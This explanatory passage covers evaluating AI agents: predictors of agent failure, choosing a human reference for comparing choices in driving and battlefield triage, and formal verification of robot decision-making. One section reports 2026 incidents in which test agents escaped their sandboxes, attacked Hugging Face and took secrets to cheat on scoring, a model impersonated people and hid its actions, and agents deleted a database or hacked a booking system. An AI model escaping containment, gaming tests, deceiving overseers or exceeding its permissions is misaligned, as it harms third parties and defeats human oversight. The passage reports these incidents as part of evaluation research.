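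Researchers call a program that makes such forecasts an assessor. *PredictaBoard* (2025) tests assessors together with the language models they assess. The assessor predicts whether the model will succeed before the model sees the task, on both familiar and new kinds of task. Testing the pair is useful because the most accurate model may not be the best one to use. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but no assessor can tell where it will fail, while another is right 80% of the time and an assessor flags every failure in advance. A company could avoid the second model's errors by giving the flagged tasks to people. With the first model, it would have to check every answer or accept that one in ten will be wrong.

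An assessor trained on one set of tasks may be useless on another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to solve this by describing every task in the same terms. It uses 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of social science and understanding other people's minds. The method has three steps:

1. Rate how much each task demands on every scale.
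2. Work out a model's level of ability on each scale from the tasks it has already attempted.
3. Compare the demands of a new task with the model's abilities and predict whether it will succeed.

A disputed refund might need little arithmetic but a good grasp of what the customer believed at the time of the sale. One could predict that a model good at arithmetic but poor at inferring beliefs would probably fail, even if nobody had tested it on refunds. This approach also explains the forecast, so the owner knows what kind of help the agent needs. However, the ratings may introduce errors. In *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to choose smaller sets of test tasks, GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5, and any demand it overlooks will be missing from the forecast.

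Forecasts made before a coding agent runs can be fairly good. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ge and colleagues, who predicted success on software repairs from features of each task. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how difficult questions are and how able candidates are. On tasks the model had not seen, its discrimination was 0.841, or 0.786 when it used only the problem description. Such a forecast would often help a manager rank jobs by risk, but it would still rate many jobs that fail as safer than jobs that succeed.

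### A hard task or a bad run

Other predictors monitor an agent while it works so that it can be stopped before it fails. Discrimination scores between 0.85 and 0.94 have been reported for many of them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that much of this success may come from recognising hard tasks rather than detecting when a particular run is going wrong.

They illustrate this with two repairs to a piece of web software, which the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent succeeded nine times on the first and once on the second. Suppose a predictor never watches a run and gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. The predictor gives the failure the higher risk in 81 pairs and the lower risk in one, and it ties on the 18 pairs that come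 from the same task. With ties counted as half, its discrimination is 0.90. Among attempts at the same task, it is 0.5, because every attempt has the same predicted risk.

In the larger collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different models. On about 80,000 runs by three Llama-3 models, a predictor that used only the failure rate of the model's other attempts at the same task scored 0.945. Among attempts by the same model at the same task, a predictor that monitored the run scored 0.54 after five steps and 0.65 after twenty. On 67,000 runs by a different model, it was still no better than chance after twenty steps. Difficulty alone also produced high scores on customer-service tasks, so the problem isn't confined to coding.

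The researchers estimate that stopping runs early would become worthwhile only if monitors scored about 0.84 to 0.93 at distinguishing successful from failing attempts at the same task. Early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. With a fixed computing budget, choosing which tasks to attempt worked better than interrupting attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a case in which a monitor with good predictions lowered an agent's success rate by disrupting runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

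The cause of a failure also determines what to do about it. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that a system may hand a failing task to another model when the first one failed only by chance. It describes a hypothetical case in which each run succeeds at random, with a probability that depends only on the task and the model. Adding an attempt by a second model looks like a great improvement in this case, but running the first model twice does even better, solving 91% of the tasks. Without that comparison, a developer would credit the second model with an improvement that came from having a second attempt.

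These results suggest that we can predict the part of an agent's failure rate that comes from the difficulty of the task. Variation between runs of the same task is still largely unpredictable early in a run, when stopping the agent would be most useful.

### Agents that went outside their tests

All these predictors forecast whether an agent will succeed, but some of the most serious surprises in 2026 came from the methods agents used. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their sealed environment and carried out the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and obtained secret information that they could use to cheat on the test.

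METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which the developers had expected to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Tests of a single agent working alone would have missed the communication between agents, which was an important part of the incident.

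OpenAI was also slow to discover what its agents had done. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed that Claude models had escaped their test environments three times. According to an earlier Anadolu report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during a test by an outside firm. According to Anadolu, the UK government's AI Security Institute described a case in which Anthropic's Mythos impersonated real people with fake accounts to get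 into a service for use in attempted cyberattacks, then tried to cover up what it had done. The institute said it had not seen such autonomy and deception before.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that people shouldn't treat every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI", and that companies like OpenAI have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied that similar behaviour had since appeared in other organisations' tests. Schneier is more convincing on whether the incidents were real, because the UK institute has no model to sell, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. But Thickstun's caution about how much to infer is reasonable. These agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, and without knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble,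 nobody can use the incidents to calculate a failure rate for ordinary agents.

At least one case reportedly came from everyday use. An Australian man asked an agent to get him a place in a full Pilates class, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. A benchmark that checked only whether the man got his place would have counted this as a success.

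Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of several failures, such as Replit's coding agent deleting a company's database. This is plausible when someone has written down the relevant rule, like "do not delete the database". It is less convincing for the incidents of 2026, because a check for broken rules covers only the rules on its list. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share. For example, an agent that broke out of its test environment every time and got the right answer would have perfect outcome consistency.

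Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, show how to put an upper limit on the chance that the next run will fail in a way that testing hasn't yet revealed. Their method relies on recognising failures when they occur during testing. Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed its records, so a calculation made at the time would have counted those runs as failure-free.

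## Does it choose as a human would have chosen, and which human?

To count an agent's failures, someone has to define failure. A refund of the wrong amount is easy to recognise because the company has a rule for refunds. But no rule specifies exactly how much a driver should slow down beside a playground, and medics disagree about which of two badly wounded soldiers to treat first. In cases like these, people often judge a machine by asking whether a person would have made the same choice. The answer depends on the reference human, meaning the person, group or idealised person whose choices they use for the comparison.

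### Whose choice counts

Whether a driverless car stops or continues at a traffic light that has just turned amber, someone would have chosen differently. A passenger who is late for a train would drive through, and most drivers on that road might do the same. A driving instructor would stop, but a panel of instructors might be divided.

When a system acts for one person, the obvious human to compare it with is its user. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, want engineers to check that a system's decisions match what its users would have wanted. One of their examples is a parking robot that may come across a pet asleep under a car. Users may want a machine to act differently from how they would act themselves. For example, a driver who often speeds may still want a self-driving car to keep to the limit when her children are inside. In deciding what she wants, she may also ignore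 the people outside the car.

An expert knows more than the user but has personal habits, which a panel of experts can partly average out. A population average includes the people the decisions affect, but also many who know nothing about the task. An idealised person avoids the faults of real people, but someone has to decide what that person would do.

### The careful and competent driver

British law judges human drivers against an idealised person. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes this "careful and competent" driver as the legal benchmark for safe driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. UN News (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle rules of June 2026 similarly require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver.

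The UK government has proposed that automated vehicles should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, considered two alternatives. Vehicles could be required to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. According to the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the average driver is a lower standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. Some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence thought the careful and competent standard was unambitious for a machine that never gets tired, while manufacturers replied that nobody had defined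 anything higher.

Nobody has clearly defined "careful and competent" either. Members of the public described it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and driving at a suitable speed, and seldom through accident rates. The draft British principles take the same approach, covering vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is more concrete. It describes a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, so a tester could observe such a person driving. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that comparisons with human drivers as a whole can hide how much drivers vary with experience, impairment and conditions.

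### Turning the driver into numbers

To use this driver in a crash test, engineers have to know what the driver would have done in a particular half-second. UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for cars that keep themselves in lane, includes a simple model for situations such as another car cutting in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to a maximum of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. If this driver has to stop from 60 km/h, the distances are as follows:

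| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the danger and reacting | 1.15 s | 19.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 9.5 m |
| Full braking until the car stops | 1.9 s | 13.6 m |
| Total | 3.65 s | 42.3 m |

If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, the modelled driver stops in time, so a system that hits it has done worse than the standard. If the obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the modelled driver hits it too, and a collision there is no evidence that the system is worse. (When another car cuts in, it is usually still moving, so the driver has to lose only the difference in speed.)

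A fixed delay is unrealistic, because people react sooner to some dangers than to others. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, therefore developed NIEON, a model of a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. The model measures response time from the moment another road user stops behaving as a driver would have expected, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. The modelled driver responds faster to a car that shoots out of a side road than to one that drifts slowly across the lane markings, because the drifting car takes longer to recognise as a threat. In reconstructions of fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, the modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's own software avoided 75%.

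The attentive driver is a demanding standard, because no real person pays attention all the time. But Waymo designed both the standard and the car, so an outside check of the driver model would make the comparison more convincing. Reaction models also cover only the last few seconds before a possible crash, so they leave out earlier precautions, such as slowing down beside a playground before any child appears. If a test starts the car and the modelled driver at the same excessive speed, both may hit a child, and the car will still seem to have met the standard.

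### Agreement beyond chance

Where the reference is a real person, we can count how often the system makes the same choice. Suppose a triage system and a doctor each sort the same 100 patients into urgent and not urgent:

| | Doctor: urgent | Doctor: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: urgent | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| System: not urgent | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 74 patients, which sounds respectable. But two people who each picked 20 patients at random would both say "urgent" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of patients on average, and both say "not urgent" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. They would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this in the same way as the gain over the base rate, but with chance agreement as the starting point:

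kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. It is so low because, as the table shows, the system found only 7 of the doctor's 20 urgent patients, and random marking would have found about 4.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so scores from two hospitals with different patients are hard to compare. If the system and the doctor had each marked 50 patients urgent and still agreed on 74, kappa would be 0.48. In this simple form, kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so sending a dying patient to the waiting room counts the same as rushing a healthy one into surgery.

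### When the experts disagree

Suppose two equally trusted doctors disagree about 20 of the 100 patients. The system can agree with only one of them on each of those 20, so even if it matches both on the other 80, its average agreement with them is 90%. A system that copied the first doctor perfectly would agree with the second on 80%. A kappa of 0.19 is therefore alarming if doctors reach 0.8 with each other, but unremarkable if they reach only 0.2.

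Some of this disagreement comes from error and some from different aims. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, a study of 32 physicians, some described the goal of triage as getting the most benefit from scarce resources, and others as finding the patients who most urgently need care. More training would not necessarily make them agree.

Comparing a system with a panel of people still leaves the question of which people it should match. Suppose 60% of doctors would treat patient A first and 40% would treat patient B first. A system that always chooses A in such cases will agree with a randomly chosen doctor 60% of the time. A system that chooses A in 60% of such cases and B in the rest reflects the profession better but agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A system designed to maximise agreement will therefore always follow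 the majority and ignore the minority.

Radiologists face a similar problem when they disagree about the edge of a tumour. Researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw, and accept the program if it stays within that range over many trials. This works because a bad outline falls outside the range. But when experts disagree about which of two patients to choose, either choice falls within the range, so a tester learns little from a single decision and has to look for patterns across many.

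### Battlefield triage and In the Moment

In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, looks for such patterns. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains why the programme began with triage by small military units. Medics have to decide quickly when values conflict, trusted experts disagree, and there is no correct answer to test an algorithm against. DARPA contrasts this with driving, where signs and traffic rules do more to determine the right decision. The programme is investigating whether people will delegate more to a system that decides as they do.

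Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) first had to describe how a medic decides. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, they measured attributes, which are stable tendencies that influence choices. One was how strongly a person favours saving the most lives. Someone with a high score might treat several moderately injured soldiers before one in critical condition. Another was how much weight a person gives to patients' quality of life afterwards. Participants took psychological tests and chose what to do in scenarios designed to force these trade-offs.

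The team then turned each person's answers into a profile. A medic who always takes a middle course and one who swings between extremes can have the same average, but the first's profile has one peak in the middle and the second's has a peak at each end. The researchers scored alignment with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two profiles differ, which is zero when they are identical. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 answers per person in each scenario. Their main experiments used about 12 answers per attribute and later six, so the profiles were rough.

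Other teams tuned language models to the attributes. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios and steered existing models by changing the models' instructions, without retraining them. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The untuned system treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. When its instructions call for high "moral desert", it treats the other person first.

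Kitware, one of the contractors, later stopped letting the language model make the final choice. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method in which the model only rates how well each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic picks the option whose rating is nearest the target. If the target is a medic's score of 0.9 for moral desert, and the model rates treating the thief first at 0.2 and treating the other person first at 0.8, the system chooses to treat the other person first. Kitware (2025) reports that tuning improved its alignment score by 31% on average.

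### Do people delegate more to a system like themselves?

In an early experiment by Cohn and colleagues with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust. After the team revised the scenarios, alignment on saving the most lives predicted trust and delegation, but alignment on quality of life did not. The researchers then rescored the same data with a new method and found that alignment on both attributes predicted trust. This finding needs to be confirmed with new data because they developed the method after seeing a disappointing result.

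*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI's choice matched the participant's own, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI, so they seemed to reinforce trust more than create it.

The largest effects come from conference slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured the attributes of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and showed them decisions by an AI tuned to be like them, one tuned to be unlike them and one left untuned. The correlation between alignment and trust was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When participants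 had to choose between the aligned AI and the untuned one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which matches the target that Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. The two results are compatible because even a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice.

Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether the decision-makers were human. Participants in a British trial in October 2025, described in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, did not learn this until afterwards. Hiding the machine prevents prejudice for or against it from affecting the ratings, but leaves open whether medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine. Smith and colleagues cite research by Bigman and Gray, who found that people prefer humans to make life-and-death decisions.

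A deeper problem with using delegation as the measure of success is that it measures trust rather than trustworthiness. One of the attributes in the study by McVay and colleagues is how far a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit. A medic who does this may willingly delegate to a system that does the same. But the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so such a system could match its user perfectly and still break the law. The wounded have the most at stake, but they took no part in choosing which human the system should match.

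### What whole populations choose

Asking everybody would give the people affected a say. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and the participant chose who would die. The researchers varied features such as the number, age, sex and social status of the possible victims, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, then estimated how much each feature changed the choices.

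Across the world, people mostly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. A group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia favoured the young much less than the others did. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. An average over all countries could therefore describe a preference that hardly any country has. A carmaker that followed local preferences would sell cars that treat the same pedestrian differently depending on the country.

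The participants were volunteers, many of them young men, so they did not represent their countries well. The dilemmas also removed all uncertainty, but a real car can seldom predict who will die, and it can usually brake. A common preference may still be a bad rule. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out choosing between victims by age or sex, regardless of public opinion.

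In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024), Takemoto gave the same test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly matched people in preferring to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people on several other features. The models also tended to be more uncompromising. Where people lean towards one option, a model may choose it nearly every time, which eliminates the minority choice, as the triage system that always picks patient A does. These models are several generations old, but the more recent GPT-4o also departed from people's choices in the experiment by He and colleagues.

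### Doing a task well and choosing like a person

*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested whether systems resemble skilled people more as they become more skilled. It ran classic psychology experiments on small models that pick one option from a list without writing any reasoning, and on some general-purpose models for comparison.

One experiment was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must work out which rule applies from being told only "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning. Hou scored each model first on playing the game itself, and then on predicting a human player's moves. For the predictions, the model saw the person's earlier moves and gave a probability for each of the four possible next moves. It scored well if it gave a high probability to the move the person made.

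A model called Nox played best of the seven open models, with 32.1% of its choices correct, but it was worse than blind guessing at predicting people. On a typical move, it gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 21%, when a guesser who treated all four options equally would give 25%. Minitaur, which its developers had trained on records of human behaviour, predicted people best, at about 26%, but got only 28.2% of its own choices right. (These probabilities are geometric averages, calculated from Hou's scores.)

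The differences are small, and every model played badly. The ranking for play also depends on how the tester turns a model's probabilities into a choice. When every model took its most probable option, Minitaur played best too, with 34.3% correct. In the Horizon task, another experiment, where players choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, Nox led the open models both at earning rewards and at predicting people. Hou's results therefore show that the rankings for playing well and for predicting people can differ, but not that they usually do.

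A system can be accurate without choosing as people do, because predicting people includes predicting their mistakes. A player who keeps using the old rule for several cards after it has changed is acting like a person but losing points. Hou found a similar gap in a memory task, where people do worse as they have more items to remember. Nox was highly accurate, but the extra items affected it much less. If a hospital chose a triage system for its high accuracy, its doctors could find the system's decisions hard to anticipate. A system chosen for its resemblance to the doctors might share their lapses of memory.

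### Should a machine copy human choices?

There is a clear case against training cars to copy human drivers. According to *Automated vehicles*, human error contributed to 88% of recorded collisions in Great Britain in 2020. A car trained to drive as people do could learn to follow other cars too closely, and it would gain little from having sensors that cover every direction at once. Copying can also preserve prejudice. If the doctors in a hospital have tended to take one group's pain less seriously, a system that always matches their decisions will repeat that bias. Participants in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* described autonomous technology as free of bias more often than they did human decision-makers. That description would be wrong for a system rewarded for matching biased decisions.

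But human practice also contains knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the reason for slowing down in Danks's example of the ball. The machine's choices also affect other people. *Automated vehicles* warns that driving that looks and feels different from a human's may bring new risks in mixed traffic, and one respondent to the government thought an overcautious car could provoke others to drive aggressively.

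Much of the dispute disappears if we separate a person's aims from their choices. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that when deciding whether to delegate, we should weigh how far a system shares our values against how accurate its beliefs are and which actions it can take. Suppose a doctor and a system both want to treat whichever of two patients is in greater danger. The doctor misjudges this in 15 cases out of 100, and the system, which has a scanner, in five. If they never misjudge the same case, they disagree in 20 cases, and the system is right in 15 of those. Training the system to match the doctor's choices would therefore make it worse at achieving the doctor's aim.

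Counting how often a system disagrees with humans does not show whether it has better information or different aims. That is a good reason to treat human choice as the default and ask those who want to depart from it to explain why. A car's stopping distance can justify braking earlier than a careful driver would. If a triage system passes over a patient whom every medic would have treated, the decision needs a reason that others can check, such as a scan showing that another patient is bleeding internally.

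Sometimes the reason is a different priority, such as saving more years of life instead of more lives. Neither a scan nor a higher kappa can settle which priority is right. Someone with the authority to set the hospital's priorities has to choose, and patients should be able to find out what was chosen. Once the priorities are written as rules, engineers can check the system's decisions against them, even where no two doctors would have agreed.

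## Can its reasoning be proved to follow the rules?

A hospital that has written its priorities as rules can test a triage system on a thousand invented patients and count the mistakes, but the next patient might still reveal a new one. Checking every case is possible if the decision-making part of the system is a small program with explicit reasons for its choices. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Matt Webster and their colleagues, many of them at the University of Liverpool, have written such programs for robots, satellites, cars and aircraft, and checked their decisions exhaustively.

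### A separate program for decisions

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a design with three layers. In an uncrewed aircraft, the bottom layer is the hardware and the middle layer is an autopilot that can fly to a given destination. The top layer, called a rational agent, chooses the destination and steps in again only if something unexpected happens or a new decision is needed.

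Programmers usually write a rational agent in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These terms name parts of the program and don't imply that the agent has a mind. The program also contains plans, which link beliefs and goals to actions. For example, a rescue robot might have a plan for when its goal is to finish the search and it believes that nobody is in its current square and that another square is still unchecked. The plan is to record the current square as empty and move to the unchecked one.

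The agent rarely handles exact measurements. Other software turns a reading such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" into a belief such as "a thruster is broken". This makes it feasible to check every case, because the agent either has such a belief or lacks it, whereas a pressure can take endlessly many values.

The Liverpool group checks these agents with an extended version of Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA. The checker runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified description of it, and tries every possibility wherever the incoming information could differ. If one of them leads the agent to break a stated rule, the checker reports the sequence of events that led to the violation, called a counterexample.

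### A robot at the kerb

A toy example shows the whole procedure. A delivery robot waits at a pedestrian crossing. It has two beliefs, about whether the signal is green and whether the road is clear, and one rule: if you believe the signal is green, cross. The two beliefs give four possible states.

| State | Believes signal is green | Believes road is clear | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
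| 1 | Yes | Yes | Crosses | Crosses |
| 2 | Yes | No | Crosses | Waits |
| 3 | No | Yes | Waits | Waits |
| 4 | No | No | Waits | Waits |

While the robot waits, new information can move it from any state to any other. Its engineers want it to cross only when it believes the road is clear. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, they write:

□(A cross → B clear)

The box means "at every moment from now on", A means "the agent does", B means "the agent believes", and the arrow means "only if". The checker goes through the states and finds a violation in state 2, where the signal turns green and the robot sees a van that hasn't stopped, but crosses anyway. The engineers change the rule to "if you believe the signal is green and the road is clear, cross", and run the checker again. Now the robot crosses only in state 1, so the property holds.

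A robot that never moved would also satisfy this property. The engineers therefore add a second one, that the robot eventually crosses, written ◇A cross, where the diamond means "at some moment". The checker rejects it because the signal might stay red for ever, and no change to the robot's program can prevent that. The engineers can prove a weaker statement:

◇(B green ∧ B clear) → ◇A cross

If the robot believes at the same moment that the signal is green and the road is clear, it will cross. The assumption about the world is now stated in the result, so anyone can read it and ask whether it is true.

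### Why they check choices and not outcomes

Engineers traditionally try to prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. The Liverpool group proves something closer to □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. The group also requires that an agent never intends something it believes will lead to harm.

Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for checking an agent's choices rather than their outcomes. First, nobody has a perfect model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. Second, we judge people in a similar way. We consider a driver safe if she takes account of everything she knows and competently makes the safest choice she can, even if a hidden patch of ice then causes a crash. Checking choices lets us distinguish an agent that knowingly does something dangerous from one that had the wrong information.

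If the robot drives in front of a van, that distinction helps its makers decide whether to repair the rule or the camera. But a robot that always believed the road was clear would satisfy □(A cross → B clear) even when it was wrong. Fisher and colleagues recognise that engineers must also analyse how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and leave that to other methods.

The proof therefore covers only part of what makes a system safe, but aviation has no equivalent check for human pilots. When regulators certify a conventional aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe. Engineers can examine whether a rational agent tries to do so.

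### Search robots, satellites and cars

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply the method to three cases.

In the first, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried by an earthquake. The checker confirmed that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes it has found someone or that the area is empty, and that a robot that never sees anyone will eventually believe it has visited every square. The researchers then added three assumptions: the sensors work, the motors work, and the person stays still. From these they proved that the robot will actually find the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has just left.

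A second robot lifts the rubble. The researchers checked each robot separately, which is much less work than checking every combination of the two. They then proved that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe the person is free, provided every message from the searcher arrives.

The satellite software was a harder test because its programmers had not designed it for verification. Satellites in low orbit pass over a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, so they need to handle many problems themselves. In this case they had to take up positions in a formation and switch to a spare fuel line if one broke. Dennis and colleagues report these results, among others, from a dual-core laptop:

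| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite with no faults eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, when one thruster may break but changing the fuel line repairs it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| When any of three thrusters may break, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
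| The leader of four satellites eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it will eventually believe they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Each result depends on stated assumptions, for example that a satellite receives a plan when it requests one, or that the other satellites report to the leader when they are in position.

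The programmers had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused faults, and on physical models in a laboratory. Model checking still found faults in the working software that these tests had missed, which is perhaps the best evidence for the method. The agent had no plan for some rapid changes, such as a thruster that reported a new fault just after a successful repair. According to Fisher and colleagues, a satellite ordered to move elsewhere while dealing with a broken fuel line could end up trying to go to two places at once.

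The third case is a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars will not collide if they keep to certain limits. Roughly, a car may speed up only if, after allowing for reaction time, it could stop behind the point where the car in front would stop if that car braked as hard as possible. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and to keep left except when overtaking, as the UK Highway Code requires. They proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes doing so is safe.

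Loos and colleagues proved that obeying the limits prevents collisions, and the proof about the agent shows that its extra goals never make it break those limits. We still need to make sure that the car calculates "safe" correctly. Dennis and colleagues give no times or state counts for the robots or the car.

### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The last section described how hard it is to specify the human whose choices a machine should match. Aviation has a partial answer in the Rules of the Air, which set out how a pilot ought to behave. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked an aircraft agent against three of the UK rules:

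1. When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right.
2. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
3. An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

The researchers chose the first two rules partly because the rules can conflict. An aircraft near an aerodrome may need to turn left to stay on its route just as another approaches head-on. The agent should give priority to avoiding the collision. To test the checker, the researchers removed that priority, as a careless programmer might, so that the agent turned right to avoid the other aircraft and then left to follow its route. The checker found the fault when it tested the first rule.

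They also wrote the agent in two ways. A simple version, which reacts to each message without beliefs or goals, took milliseconds to check against a rule. The version with beliefs, goals and 44 plans took minutes or hours, but it makes sophisticated behaviour easier to program, such as judging what another pilot intends. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, its pilot is probably about to turn left, and a good pilot would then turn left too, despite the first rule. When the researchers gave the agent this ability, they also had to change the property. The new property required the agent to turn right only if it believed the other aircraft would turn right or didn't know what the other aircraft would do.

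This change is sensible, but the researchers rewrote the rule to fit the behaviour they wanted. A model checker cannot determine whether such an exception is wise, so experienced pilots have to judge that and a regulator has to accept the exception.

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues went on to write 23 properties. They based most of these on interviews with experts about good practice that the rules don't mention. For instance, the agent must check its fuel before it taxis. It must also stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete, which a human pilot wouldn't need to be told.

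Some of the translations lose a lot. Three separate rules about avoiding other aircraft all became the same property:

□(B intruder → ◇B emergency-avoid)

If the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to its emergency procedure. The agent leaves the actual turn to a route planner, which the researchers assume will choose a safe path. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an agent that switched after the collision would satisfy the property. The property excludes ignoring an intruder altogether, but it is much weaker than the rules pilots follow.

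Verifying a rule with a numerical limit requires a model of the physical world. To check that an aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues added positions, speeds and headings to their model, and based the manoeuvre on one from a flight simulator. They verified the rule for a single head-on encounter at constant height, varying the range of the aircraft's sensor in steps of one metre. This covers one kind of encounter very thoroughly, but not an aircraft that climbs into the path from below.

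### Which rule to break

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. An aircraft with a failing engine, for example, may have nowhere to land without putting someone at risk. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that an autonomous system will inevitably have to choose whether to obey a rule, and may face a difficult ethical decision.

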